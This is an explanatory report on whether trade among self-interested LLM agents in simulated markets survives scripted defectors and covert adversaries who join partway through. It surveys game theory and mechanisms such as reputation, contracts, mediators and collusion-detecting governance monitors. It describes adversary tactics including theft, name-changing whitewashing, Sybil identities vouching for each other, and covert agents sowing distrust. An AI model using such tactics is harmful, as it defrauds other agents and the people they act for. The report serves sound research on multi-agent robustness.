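# Does cooperation among trading LLM agents survive adversaries who join partway through?

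## The question and its basic concepts

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in text, carries out the action the model chooses, and describes the result. Researchers have placed groups of LLM agents in simulated markets where each agent makes one good, needs other goods, and can cheat its partner in any exchange. Even agents instructed to pursue only their own gain can come to trade reliably over many rounds. Researchers know much less about what happens to that trade when outsiders join.

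Suppose eighteen agents have traded for fifty rounds with few broken promises. In round 51, four strangers enter who accept whatever they are sent and never send anything back. The eighteen may notice within a few rounds and shun the four. They may also grow wary of one another and stop trading with partners who never cheated anyone. Or they may shut out every stranger from then on, including an honest one who arrives in round 60. The numbers come from *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, in which Ng and Shen (2026) built a simulated marketplace of this kind and added defectors to it in waves.

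In open marketplaces, buyers and sellers who have never met rely on public ratings, as *BazaarBench* (2026) points out, and LLM agents can now look for items and negotiate prices on a user's behalf. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among LLM agents, treats safety as depending less on one well-behaved agent than on whether a population keeps behaving well as its membership changes.

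### What an agent's trust consists of

The model behind a trading agent keeps no memory between rounds. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the game, and the program sends it a new prompt each round. Everything the agent knows about a partner is in that prompt. In Ng and Shen's market, the prompt lists the agent's stock, its neighbours, its incoming messages and the offers awaiting an answer. It also gives a lifetime tally for every past partner (trades, defections, cooperation rate) and the details of the last five rounds. Even fifty rounds of cooperation with a partner take up only a few lines of the prompt, and a stranger has no trading record there at all.

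Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, measured how much those lines affect cooperation. They had small groups of agents play simple games of cooperation and betrayal for up to 500 rounds, and varied the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides. In one game Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated 36% of the time when it could see no past rounds and 100% of the time when it could see one. In another game Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds visible and changed only the text, replacing 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tried.

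Training still determines how cooperative an agent is at the start. With no history, the small model Mistral-7B cooperated 82% of the time in the game where Llama cooperated 36% of the time. But the trust that particular agents build during a run is stored in the prompt. A stranger's messages arrive in the same prompt as the trading record, so a stranger can try to influence the trust between two other agents without trading with either.

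Small changes in wording can also affect cooperation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same strategic character in two formats, one plain and one descriptive. Over thirty paired runs of a ten-round game, cooperation was 98.2% with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one. Changing the format of the game history moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points and had no significant effect on the other three models. The 75-point difference from rephrasing the character is as large as any effect one would expect from an adversary, so a result from a single prompt deserves caution.

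### One exchange and its payoffs

Suppose two agents each need a good that only the other can make. Producing a unit costs 1 and consuming a needed unit yields 3. These are Ng and Shen's values, in a market reduced to a single swap. If both deliver, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If one delivers and the other produces nothing, the one who delivers gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither delivers, or if they never agree to trade, both get 0.

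| | Partner delivers | Partner does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent delivers** | agent 2, partner 2 | agent −1, partner 3 |
| **Agent does not deliver** | agent 3, partner −1 | agent 0, partner 0 |

In the table, if the partner delivers, the agent earns 3 by cheating and 2 by delivering. If the partner cheats, the agent earns 0 by cheating and loses 1 by delivering. Cheating is better by 1 in either case. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two agents who both follow this reasoning end up with 0 each when they could have had 2 each. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police invite to betray each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives an example with the same structure in which Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide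 whether to hand theirs over.

The wider class is the social dilemma, a game with any number of players in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates, yet each player does better by free-riding on the rest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs in four such games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. When the models played only once, the recent ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most of the games. So the models do not reliably cooperate by default, and the rules of the game have to make cooperation worthwhile for each player.

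Repetition is the simplest such rule. Suppose both agents expect to meet again and each will stop trading with a partner who has cheated. An agent that cheats then gets 3 instead of 2 in this round but gives up 2 in every later round. If even one more round is certain to follow in which both would have delivered, honesty earns 4 over the two rounds and cheating earns 3. This works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they know, both cheat in that round because they have no future trade to lose. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters, including Tewolde and colleagues, therefore often let chance decide whether another round follows.

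With the same numbers, if every honest agent drops a partner after one theft, each honest agent loses at most 4 units to four thieves, or 12 if every wasted exchange took the place of a good one. Six good exchanges make up for even the larger loss. Theft is therefore a small, one-time loss for a group that remembers well. The loss is far larger if two honest agents stop trading with each other, because each then loses 2 units in every round they would have traded, for as long as the suspicion lasts.

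### Who enters

An honest newcomer has the same goal as the original agents, which is to benefit itself, and it has no instruction to harm anyone. It will deliver if doing so is in its interest. Its arrival adds a possible trading partner, and if the group refuses to deal with it, each side forgoes 2 per exchange.

A scripted defector is a short program that always takes and never gives. The argument from repetition does not apply to it, because it does not weigh future trade against present theft. Its weakness is that it is easy to recognise, because it cheats each partner in their first exchange and in every later one.

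A covert adversary poses as an ordinary participant. It may behave well for a while, spread doubt about others, or push a group towards a bad agreement without breaking any rules. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) places such an adversary among cooperative LLM negotiators who meet repeatedly, and has each agent write an assessment of the others to carry into the next game. The assessments could be accurate and still not significantly improve outcomes unless the agents also had guidance on how to use them.

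None of the four strangers has a record on the day they arrive. LLM agents do not seem to treat a blank record as a warning. When Tewolde and colleagues rematched their models with changing partners and showed them each partner's past, the models, oddly, cooperated more with partners who had no history yet than with partners who had cooperated in the previous round. Even so, in two of the four games, every model except Google's Gemini defected in at least half of its opening moves. Those opening moves differ somewhat from the case of the four strangers, because at that point nobody has a record, not just the newcomers. An adversary can also become a stranger again by dropping its identity and returning under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

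### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "stable"

Researchers use the term "injection" for the arrival of newcomers or adversaries at a set round. After an injection, the honest agents' gains may not fall, may fall and recover, or may settle at a lower level. Trade may also collapse, with gains at zero or below because agents have stopped exchanging or keep producing goods for thieves. Ng and Shen count a mechanism as robust if the honest agents' cumulative gains stay above zero under the strongest attack and hold up against the gains in a market with no mechanism under the same attack. This standard is weaker than the word "robust" suggests, because it excludes collapse but allows a large, lasting loss.

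*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives a small example of cooperation breaking down and recovering. Two agents each choose a quantity, and they cooperate by both keeping it low. In round 6 the experimenters made one agent betray the other by raising its quantity to 5.625, and the victim retaliated with 5.0. In round 7 they had the betrayer cut its quantity to 2.5 as a kind of apology, and the victim came back down to 3.75. Cooperation returned because the betrayer made amends, which a scripted defector never does. A market can therefore recover from a scripted defector only if the other agents avoid trading with it.

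Resistance is how little cooperation or welfare falls after an injection. Recovery is how far and how fast it comes back. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, treat them as separate parts of resilience and measure each against a reference run, which is the same system without the disturbance. Their failure profile F takes the stretch from the disturbance to the lowest point and divides the welfare in the disturbed run by the welfare in the reference run. Their recovery profile G does the same for the stretch from the lowest point to a time at which the experimenter expects the system to have settled. A value of 1 means no loss. They do not assume that the system recovers fully. The score for one disturbance is

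J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b)

where t is the time before the disturbance, a the length of the fall and b the length of the recovery. It is an average in which the quiet time counts as 1, so the same fall scores better after a long calm than after a short one.

An invented example shows how resistance and recovery can differ. Two markets each earn 2 per agent per round until strangers enter. Market A drops at once to 1.6 and stays there. Market B drops to 0.8 and climbs steadily back to 2 over twenty rounds. Over those twenty rounds, G is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. Over fifty rounds, it is 0.8 for A and 0.88 for B. G is equal for the two markets at thirty rounds, so which one is more "stable" depends on how many rounds are measured. Ng and Shen argue that recovery matters more than resistance. In this example, that is true only if the next wave of strangers arrives more than thirty rounds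 after the first.

### What each mechanism does about a stranger

A mechanism is a rule or service added to the game to make cooperation profitable. Several mechanisms can do little about a new agent until it has cheated another agent.

Memory is an agent's own record of its partners. It starts out blank for a newcomer, so it protects only agents that have already dealt with that newcomer. Reputation passes information about a theft to agents who have not met the thief, so fewer of them have to be robbed to find out. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the score a stranger starts with. Ng and Shen start everyone at a perfect 1.0, and a newcomer's first theft lowers that only to 0.9. Under governance, an outside monitor warns, fines or suspends agents by fixed rules. The monitor can also act only after an agent has done something to judge. In Ng and Shen's version, one trigger is defection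 in more than 40% of an agent's trades over the last five rounds.

Contracts and mediators can work at the first meeting. A contract attaches an enforced payment or penalty to each side's actions. With the penalty of 6 that Ng and Shen use, an agent that cheats in the simple exchange ends up with 3 − 6 = −3 instead of the 2 it would have earned by delivering, and its victim ends up with 5. Neither side needs to know anything about the other's past, but the stranger has to sign the contract. A mediator is a neutral party that carries out the exchange, by rules known in advance, for those who delegate to it. If both sides delegate, neither can cheat. If the stranger declines, the honest side is safe only if the rules cancel the trade.

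Contracts and mediators are therefore likely to help mainly with resistance, and memory, reputation and governance mainly with recovery. But mediators can also help with recovery, because an agent that has just lost goods to a stranger can resume trading through a mediator at once, without first working out whom to trust. Ng and Shen credit their mediator with recovery for much the same reason.

### The direct evidence

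Ng and Shen's marketplace appears to be the only trading experiment with LLM agents in which defectors join partway through. It tests eight sets of rules once each, with every agent running on DeepSeek-V3. Given what Ye and colleagues found about phrasing, that is a weak basis for ranking mechanisms. Other experiments share some of its features. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues add over-harvesting agents to a group sharing a stock of apples, but the agents don't trade. Liu and colleagues test memory over hundreds of rounds, but with the same partners throughout. Tewolde and colleagues compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts across six models, but add no adversaries after play begins.

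## What game theory predicts when strangers join a trading group

In the simple exchange described above, honest trade gives each side 2, while in a theft the thief gains 3 and the victim loses 1. These payoffs determine how likely future trade must be for honesty to be more profitable than theft, and how many thieves a trusting agent can meet and still gain overall. Both thresholds change when partners rotate, thieves can change their names, or an outside institution handles the trade.

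### Two thresholds

Let d be the probability that another round follows the current one. Two honest partners then expect 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − d). Suppose each of them responds to a theft by never delivering to the thief again. A thief gets 3 in this round and 0 in every later one. Honesty pays at least as well when

2/(1 − d) ≥ 3, which means d ≥ 1/3.

A game with d = 1/3 lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so this threshold is low. Tewolde and colleagues set d to 0.8 in their experiments, which gives an average of five rounds.

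The calculation assumes that the same two agents meet every round, that each sees at once whether the other cheated, that both weigh future gains by their probability, and that the thief has nobody else to trade with. The last assumption is the most doubtful in a market, because a thief can move on to a partner who doesn't know about the theft and get 3 again.

Now take an agent that delivers to everyone without looking at records. If a share q of its partners always defect, it earns 2 in a fraction 1 − q of its trades and loses 1 in the rest, for an average of

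2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

When four thieves join eighteen honest agents, 4 of each honest agent's 21 possible partners are thieves, so q is 0.19 and the average payoff from blind trade is 1.43. Blind trade beats no trade as long as q is below 2/3, where the average falls to zero. But an agent that robbed the same partners would average 3(1 − q), which is always 1 more.

An agent with memory does much better, because each thief can rob it only once. Suppose it offers every stranger one trial trade and continues only if the stranger delivers, with probability d of each further trade. If q is now the share of thieves among strangers, the trial is worth

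(1 − q) · 2/(1 − d) − q,

which is positive as long as q is below 2/(3 − d). At d = 0.9 the limit is 95.2%. An honest newcomer then brings ten good trades on average, and it pays to test strangers even if nineteen in twenty are thieves. On these numbers, a group that shuts out all strangers after one bad wave is making an expensive mistake.

### When partners change every round

Suppose the eighteen agents meet at random and each remembers only its own trades. A thief gains 1 by cheating and loses one partner, whom it would have met about once in seventeen rounds. Honesty does at least as well as cheating only if 2d/(17(1 − d)) is at least 1, which requires d to be at least 17/19, or 0.895. In a group of N agents the threshold is (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.98 for a hundred agents. If every agent learned of the theft at once and refused to trade with the thief, the threshold would fall back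 to 1/3 for a group of any size. Reputation therefore helps most in large groups, where any two agents rarely meet.

Refusing to trade with a thief who robbed somebody else is a form of third-party punishment. *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules that oblige third parties to punish, because such rules bind a whole community and not just the two sides of a dispute. Economists call this community enforcement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* points out that the threat of exclusion supports cooperation in small groups whose members can observe one another, while large groups with little information have to rely on the threat that non-cooperation will spread.

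Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) analyses that threat for agents that meet at random, cannot recognise one another and see only their own exchanges. In the strategy set out in Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), everyone starts by cooperating, but once either side defects in an exchange, both agents defect against everybody from then on. Suppose one of eighteen agents defects in round 1. It and its partner both defect in round 2. At the fastest, four agents defect in round 3, eight in round 4, sixteen in round 5 and all eighteen in round 6. The spread usually takes longer because defectors also meet one another.

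Because nobody can single out a thief, the only deterrent is a collapse in cooperation that eventually reaches the thief too, even though most of those punished did nothing wrong. If agents care enough about the future, the threat of this collapse keeps everyone honest from the start.

The threat may not be credible, though. An agent robbed in round 1 may reason that only one other agent has defected so far, and that continuing to cooperate would slow the spread of defection. To show that agents would carry out the punishment, Kandori had to assume that cooperating with a defector causes a large loss. Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

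Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) fixes this with a public signal. After each round, everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, all agents return to cooperation, whatever they saw in earlier rounds. With a threshold of 0.9, such an amnesty comes every ten rounds on average. Min, in lecture slides with the same title, distinguishes two uses of the signal. It brings everyone back to cooperation in the same round, which matters because an agent only slightly prefers to cooperate even when all the others do. It also limits the punishment, so a robbed agent has less to gain from slowing the spread of defection, which an amnesty will stop anyway.

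Very patient agents can manage without the signal. They split the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as the first game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as the second. A theft in round 11 then spoils only the first game, but that game never recovers.

Contagion also depends on what the agents gain from punishing. In Pei's example, a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. A buyer who has met one bad seller gains nothing by distrusting the next, so Kandori's strategy cannot sustain honest trade in this game. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) prove that large, patient communities can still cooperate in such games, but with a more complex strategy that delays punishment until most buyers have reason to take part. A simulated market where only one side can cheat may therefore react to theft quite differently from one where both can.

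### One defector who never stops

Ellison's amnesty restores cooperation after occasional mistakes because everyone is then willing to cooperate again. But a scripted defector restarts the contagion with its next theft. Ellison warned that one player who always defected would undo his result, and *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from that warning.

Suppose some players are "bad types" who never cooperate. Under Kandori's strategy, cooperation then lasts only if the group contains no bad types. If each agent is independently bad with probability ε, a group of N agents has no bad types with probability (1 − ε)^N. For 22 agents and ε = 5%, this probability is 32%.

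Better strategies do not solve the problem as long as agents are anonymous and cannot communicate. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the average gain of rational players goes to zero as the group grows, however patient they are, if the number of players who always defect is hard to predict. A rational player can always pretend to be one of them, and is deterred only if one more defector than expected visibly reduces everyone's cooperation. If the group might contain anywhere from forty to sixty defectors, one more has no noticeable effect on how much the others cooperate.

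In this result, uncertainty about the number of defectors hurts cooperation more than the number itself does. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but do not prove, that patient players can still cooperate if everyone knows that exactly n of N players are bad. Each rational player would then earn what it gets by always cooperating, which in the units of the simple exchange is 2 − 3n/(N − 1), the blind trader's average from above. Their prediction also requires that this payoff not be negative.

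They consider two remedies. The first is to split the population into smaller groups, which loses the trade between them. If the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size under Kandori's strategy is about 1/ε, or twenty agents when 5% are bad. The second is to let agents recognise one another and talk. Each agent keeps a blacklist of players who have defected against a rational player, shares it before every exchange, and defects against anyone on it. Without communication, cooperation in a large group fails if (1 − d)√N is large, even when agents recognise one another. With communication, cooperation is possible if (1 − d) log N is small, and log N grows far more slowly than √N. For ten thousand agents, √N is 100 and the natural logarithm of N is about 9.

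The markets in this report are closer to the second remedy, because LLM agents usually see their partners' names and can send messages. They therefore don't need to punish innocent traders, but whether they do so anyway is an empirical question.

### Which invaders a cooperative population can resist

The results so far assume agents who calculate. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that strategies that earn more become more common. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) asked when a strategy that nearly everyone uses can resist a rare alternative. Such a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it can resist every rare alternative.

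In a population whose members trade in long-lasting pairs and stop trading with any partner who steals once, a rare defector earns 3 from each partner, while residents earn 2/(1 − d) from one another. The defector does worse when d exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before.

An agent that always delivers, even to a known defector, is harder to keep out. Among honest partners it earns the same as the residents, so it can become common by chance. Suppose these unconditional cooperators reach a share x of the population. A defector then earns 3 from each resident and 3/(1 − d) from each unconditional cooperator. It outperforms the residents once x exceeds 1 − 1/(3d), which is 63% at d = 0.9. A group that has met no defectors for a long time can therefore lose its protection without any visible change in behaviour.

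Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, showed that the difficulty is general. One combination they discuss is close to a real injection. The residents play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A wary newcomer plays the same way but opens with a theft, so the two take turns stealing from each other for as long as they meet. At d = 0.9, a resident expects to earn 8.9 from that relationship, compared with 20 from an ordinary one. A more forgiving resident, who retaliates only after two thefts in a row, loses 1 in the opening round and then trades normally, for a total of 17. The forgiving strategy therefore spreads once a few wary newcomers are present. The wary strategy also spreads, because a wary newcomer earns 21 from a forgiving resident, more than honest agents earn from each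 other.

A newcomer who means no harm may still open with defection, as several of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did in some games. Residents who copy every move may then get caught in a lasting cycle of retaliation with that newcomer, and residents who end trade after one theft lose a partner who would have delivered from round 2 on.

The same arithmetic applies to recovery from a complete collapse. In a population of defectors, an agent that offers one trial trade loses 1 to each defector and gains 2/(1 − d) from each partner like itself. At d = 0.9, it needs just under 5% of its partners to be like itself to come out ahead. Axelrod and Hamilton likewise argued that cooperation can start from a small cluster.

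For LLM agents, evolution might mean that users switch to models that earn more, as Tewolde and colleagues interpret it, or that agents copy successful neighbours. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second interpretation in a trust system for a market in AI services. It adds a term to each provider's expected revenue that rises with others' trust in that provider, and proves that cooperative strategies can then be stable against rare deviant ones. But this kind of stability applies only to invaders who are rare and whose numbers depend on their success. Four thieves among 22 agents are not rare, and scripted defectors stay in the game however badly they do.

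### When a new name costs nothing

All of these defences assume that a thief keeps its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when agents can change their names. If the group gives every stranger full trust, an agent that robs a partner and returns under a new name earns 3 in every round, while an honest agent earns 2. Honest trade then cannot last among self-interested agents, however much they care about the future.

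The group has to make a new name worth less than an honest record. Suppose newcomers must deliver once without receiving anything. An agent that cheats and renames itself gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Cheating is not worthwhile if 3d is at least 1, so d must again be at least 1/3. If established agents instead refuse a newcomer's first trade, the newcomer gets 0 rather than 2, and the threshold rises to 1/2.

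Honest newcomers bear the loss too, because they can't be told apart from dishonest ones on arrival. One free delivery leaves the newcomer 3 worse off than a normal first trade would. The established partner gains 1 of that, and the other 2 are lost. A refused trade loses 4, 2 on each side. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better as long as names are free. They conclude that distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new identities are easy to get. An entry fee can replace the wasted trade with a payment, and an identifier that each participant can obtain only once prevents cheaters from returning under new names.

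Whitewashing also makes a newcomer without a record more likely to be a thief. Suppose one honest newcomer arrives every ten rounds, while four thieves rename themselves every round. Over ten rounds the group sees 41 new names, and 40 of them (97.6%) belong to thieves. That is above the 95.2% limit from the trial-trade calculation. If the same four thieves had kept fixed names, trial trades would have been well worth making. Many reputation rules also give newcomers good standing. The rule that Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof labels every agent "good" until it misbehaves, so renaming always clears a bad label. Their models also cooperated more with partners who had no history, which is the opposite of what Friedman and Resnick recommend.

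In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many identities at once. The identities can vouch for each other, record successful trades that never took place, and jointly accuse honest agents. Requiring an initial payment from each newcomer helps little if the payment goes to another identity of the same owner. Shared blacklists are also vulnerable, because a false entry can end trade between two honest agents. The trust formula of Wang and colleagues averages the opinions of an agent's trusted neighbours, weighted by how much the agent trusts each one, so identities that earned trust earlier can vouch for a new one. Where participants vote on the rules, as in the mediator and contract games of Tewolde and colleagues, a Sybil attacker gets many votes.

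### What institutions add

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem at the fairs of Champagne, where traders from distant towns might never meet twice. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a private judge, the law merchant, who cannot force anyone to pay. Before trading, a merchant pays a small fee to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner then cheats, the merchant can complain to the judge, who awards damages. The judge records any cheat who does not pay, and merchants who check the record refuse to trade with him.

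In the simple exchange, damages of 3 would bring the victim from −1 back to 2 and leave a cheater who pays them with 0. Ignoring fees, paying is worthwhile if the value of the future trade it protects, 2d/(1 − d), is at least 3, so d must be at least 0.6. Merchants need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, which they can learn without having met him.

A scripted defector will not pay a judgment against it, but the record of unpaid judgments still limits the damage. If each agent relies on its own memory, four thieves can rob each of eighteen honest agents once, for a total of 72 thefts. If everyone consults an up-to-date record and each thief makes one exchange per round, the total falls to four, because each thief can steal only once. If new names are free, the record is worthless, because a cheat can return under a name with no unpaid judgment. *Social Norms and Community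 Enforcement* shows more generally that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that is updated by fixed rules.

*Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators, which need no record of past behavior. Suppose the mediator withholds the goods whenever only one side delegates. Delegating then yields 2 if the partner also delegates, and the same as defecting if the partner does not. An honest agent therefore never loses by delegating, even if d is zero and the stranger has repeatedly changed its name. The mediator prevents the stranger from stealing the goods, though the stranger can still refuse to trade.

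Tewolde and colleagues bring four mechanisms together in one theorem. Take any game with a stable but poor outcome, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that is better for every player. They prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support the better outcome in equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from its strategy at any point in the game. The proofs share one idea, which is that everyone follows the good plan until somebody departs from it and then reverts to the poor outcome. What differs is how the departure becomes unprofitable:

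- Repetition needs a high enough d, because the threat is the loss of future trade with the same partners.
- Reputation needs a high enough d as well, and records that go back without limit and include the partners' partners. An agent that defects against a thief must keep its good name, and without the longer record nobody can tell punishment from theft.
- A mediator removes the chance to cheat, as described above, so d does not matter.
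- A contract makes anyone who fails to deliver pay the partner who did. In the simple exchange any payment above 1 makes delivery the better choice, whatever the partner does.

The theorem shows that full cooperation is possible under each of the four mechanisms, but it doesn't predict that cooperation will happen. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection, with everyone rejecting the contract if there is one, is also an equilibrium. The mechanisms also performed very differently in their experiments. Promises alone don't make cooperation an equilibrium in a single exchange, because a newcomer that promises to deliver still does better by not delivering. Talk helps Sugaya and Wolitzky's players only because it carries information about past behavior into later rounds.

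### What contracts cannot cover

Contracts work in the simple exchange because anyone can check whether a delivery took place. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) considers situations in which a contract cannot distinguish between circumstances that call for different actions, so any rule it sets will be wrong in some of them. The paper proves that self-interested agents in these situations fall short of the best total outcome under every mechanism in the class it considers. Ng and Shen cite this result as a reason to test instructions that make agents care about the group.

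In a simple invented example, two traders exchange goods under a contract that can verify only that a parcel arrived, not the quality of what is inside. A good unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to the buyer, while a shoddy one costs 0.2 and is worth 1. Each trader saves 0.8 by sending a shoddy unit, so both do, and each earns 0.8 instead of the 2 they would have earned by both sending good units. The contract prevents outright theft, but the traders still miss out on most of the possible gain.

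Huang and colleagues assume that, under any mechanism, there is a positive probability of circumstances in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The theorem's shortfall follows almost directly from this assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. For a particular market, it is therefore useful to ask how much of what matters can be verified under a contract.

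Their solution is prosocial agents, which add λ times everyone's total payoff to their own. In the example, sending the good unit costs the sender 0.8 and raises the total by 1.2, so an agent does it if λ is at least 2/3. But Huang and colleagues analyse only groups whose agents all share the same λ, and a hostile stranger does not share it. Delivering to a thief in the original exchange costs the agent 1, gives the thief 3 and raises the total by 2. An agent with λ above 1/2 would therefore keep delivering to a thief it had already identified, because the thief's gains count towards the total. Huang and colleagues recognise that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and they call for ways to certify that a partner is cooperative. Without such a check, a prosocial group that admits newcomers would be less protected than a selfish one.

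### Predictions, and the limits of equilibrium

If agents keep separate records for each partner and cannot change their names, each scripted defector should steal about once from each honest agent, and gains should dip only briefly. The dip should be smaller if agents share records, and the difference should grow with group size. Trade among the original agents should hardly change. If it also falls, suspicion is spreading in the way Kandori described, and gains should stay low while the defectors remain active, unless agents learn to single them out.

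The share of adversaries should make little difference to how well mediators and contracts work, as long as honest agents use them. Reputation and governance should work well against defectors that keep their names but fail against those that change them. An experimenter can test this by giving the same scripted defectors new names at set intervals. Where renaming is possible, protecting the group should also lead to worse treatment of honest newcomers, so an experiment needs to include some to measure this effect. If goods vary in hidden quality, contracts should prevent theft without maximizing gains.

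These predictions describe where a group might settle, and equilibrium theory explains little about how it gets there. The strongest kind of equilibrium used here covers what players do after somebody departs from the plan, but it assumes that everyone plays their best response from then on, which a scripted defector does not do. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for such players, but everyone in their model knows from the start how likely each possible number of them is. Agents that have traded for fifty rounds in a closed group may never have considered that strangers could join. If they gave that event zero probability, Bayes' rule does not determine what they should believe once it happens.

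The theory also does not predict which equilibrium follows a shock or how many rounds the change takes. Both cooperation and universal defection remain possible. Language models do not always play the strategy the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

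## A trading experiment that adds defectors in three waves

The first phase of the study that Ng and Shen published in July 2026 comes closest to testing these predictions. They ran one market under eight sets of rules. One set allowed only communication, and the other seven each added a mechanism. In every run, scripted defectors joined in three waves.

### The market

Eighteen agents make and trade three goods, A, B and C. Six can make only A, six only B and six only C, and each agent needs the two goods it can't make. As in the simple exchange, an agent loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each needed unit it consumes. There is no money, so agents barter. An agent that makes two units, swaps one for each good it needs and consumes both earns 6 − 2 = 4 in that round. An agent that makes two units but finds no partner loses 2.

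Ng and Shen draw a random network of agents for each run, and agents can trade and exchange private messages only with their neighbours. Each agent has 7 to 9 neighbours, including at least three that make each good it needs. Agents can also broadcast messages to everyone under their own names.

Each round has five steps. First, every stock of goods shrinks by 20%, with the remainder rounded down to whole units. Agents then decide how much to produce. After that, they send messages and use whatever mechanism is in force, settle their trades, and consume what they need. Because goods spoil, an agent cannot build up a reserve to get through a bad period.

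One agent proposes a trade, and the other can accept, reject or defect. Accepting means both agents deliver, while defecting means taking the offered goods and sending nothing. An honest agent can therefore cheat only when it answers an offer. The scripted defectors never deliver at settlement and produce goods only to lure other agents into trades.

All honest agents run on the open model DeepSeek-V3. Their prompt describes a trader with no loyalty to others, whose only goal is its own total utility, meaning what it gains from consumption minus what it pays. Before acting, each agent writes an assessment of its situation, its partners' reliability and its plan for the round. The prompt gives the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so agents can't reason backwards from a known end.

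In all eight conditions, agents' memory of each partner consists of the lifetime tally and five rounds of detail described earlier. The tally counts defections by either side, so once the details drop out of view, an agent can't tell from the tally who cheated whom. Ng and Shen also mention a public ledger that honest agents can check, but the prompt they print doesn't include one.

The communication-only market therefore still has a mechanism, since Tewolde and colleagues count repeated play with memory as one. Conditions for it were good in this market. Agents made 12,563 trades over the 200 rounds, or up to seven per honest agent per round, with seven to nine neighbours to choose from. At that pace, neighbours could identify a thief within a few rounds, even without a reputation system.

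### Seven mechanisms

Mediation follows the design of Tewolde and colleagues. Before the first round, each agent proposes rules for what a mediator does when both sides of a trade delegate to it and when only one does. In each case the mediator can carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel. Agents approve as many proposals as they like, and the winning rules apply for the whole run. Each side then decides, trade by trade, whether to delegate. Delegating is free, and if both sides do it, neither can cheat.

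Under contracting, two neighbours can sign a contract that specifies what each will deliver. An agent that breaks it pays the victim 6. Agents propose, review, sign and execute each contract, so it takes more decisions than an ordinary trade.

Global reputation gives every agent a public score, which starts at 1.0. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent delivered. A newcomer that cheats every time has a score of 0.59 after five thefts and drops below 0.5 only after the seventh. But agents also see the raw trade counts next to the score, so they can spot a thief sooner.

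Network rewiring lets agents use the reputation scores to decide when to cut links to neighbours and request links to others. Ng and Shen took the idea from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which LLM agents form opinions of one another, gossip, and choose whom to stay connected to.

Governance adapts the monitor that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built to stop LLM agents from colluding in a simulated market. In Ng and Shen's version, four things count against an agent:

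- defecting in more than 40% of its trades over the last five rounds
- defecting against the same partner at least three times in five rounds
- producing less than half its usual amount for three rounds in a row
- completing fewer than two trades in the last five rounds

An agent that meets any of these conditions gets a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then a three-round suspension from production and trade. After two clean rounds in a row, it starts to move back down the scale. The last two conditions penalise agents for withdrawing from the market, even if they haven't cheated anyone.

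Costly sanctions let any agent give up some of its own utility to punish another, and the target loses 3 units for each unit given up. The target doesn't learn who punished it, but everyone learns that a punishment took place. This 3-to-1 ratio comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which groups of LLM agents could choose to join an institution with rewards and punishments.

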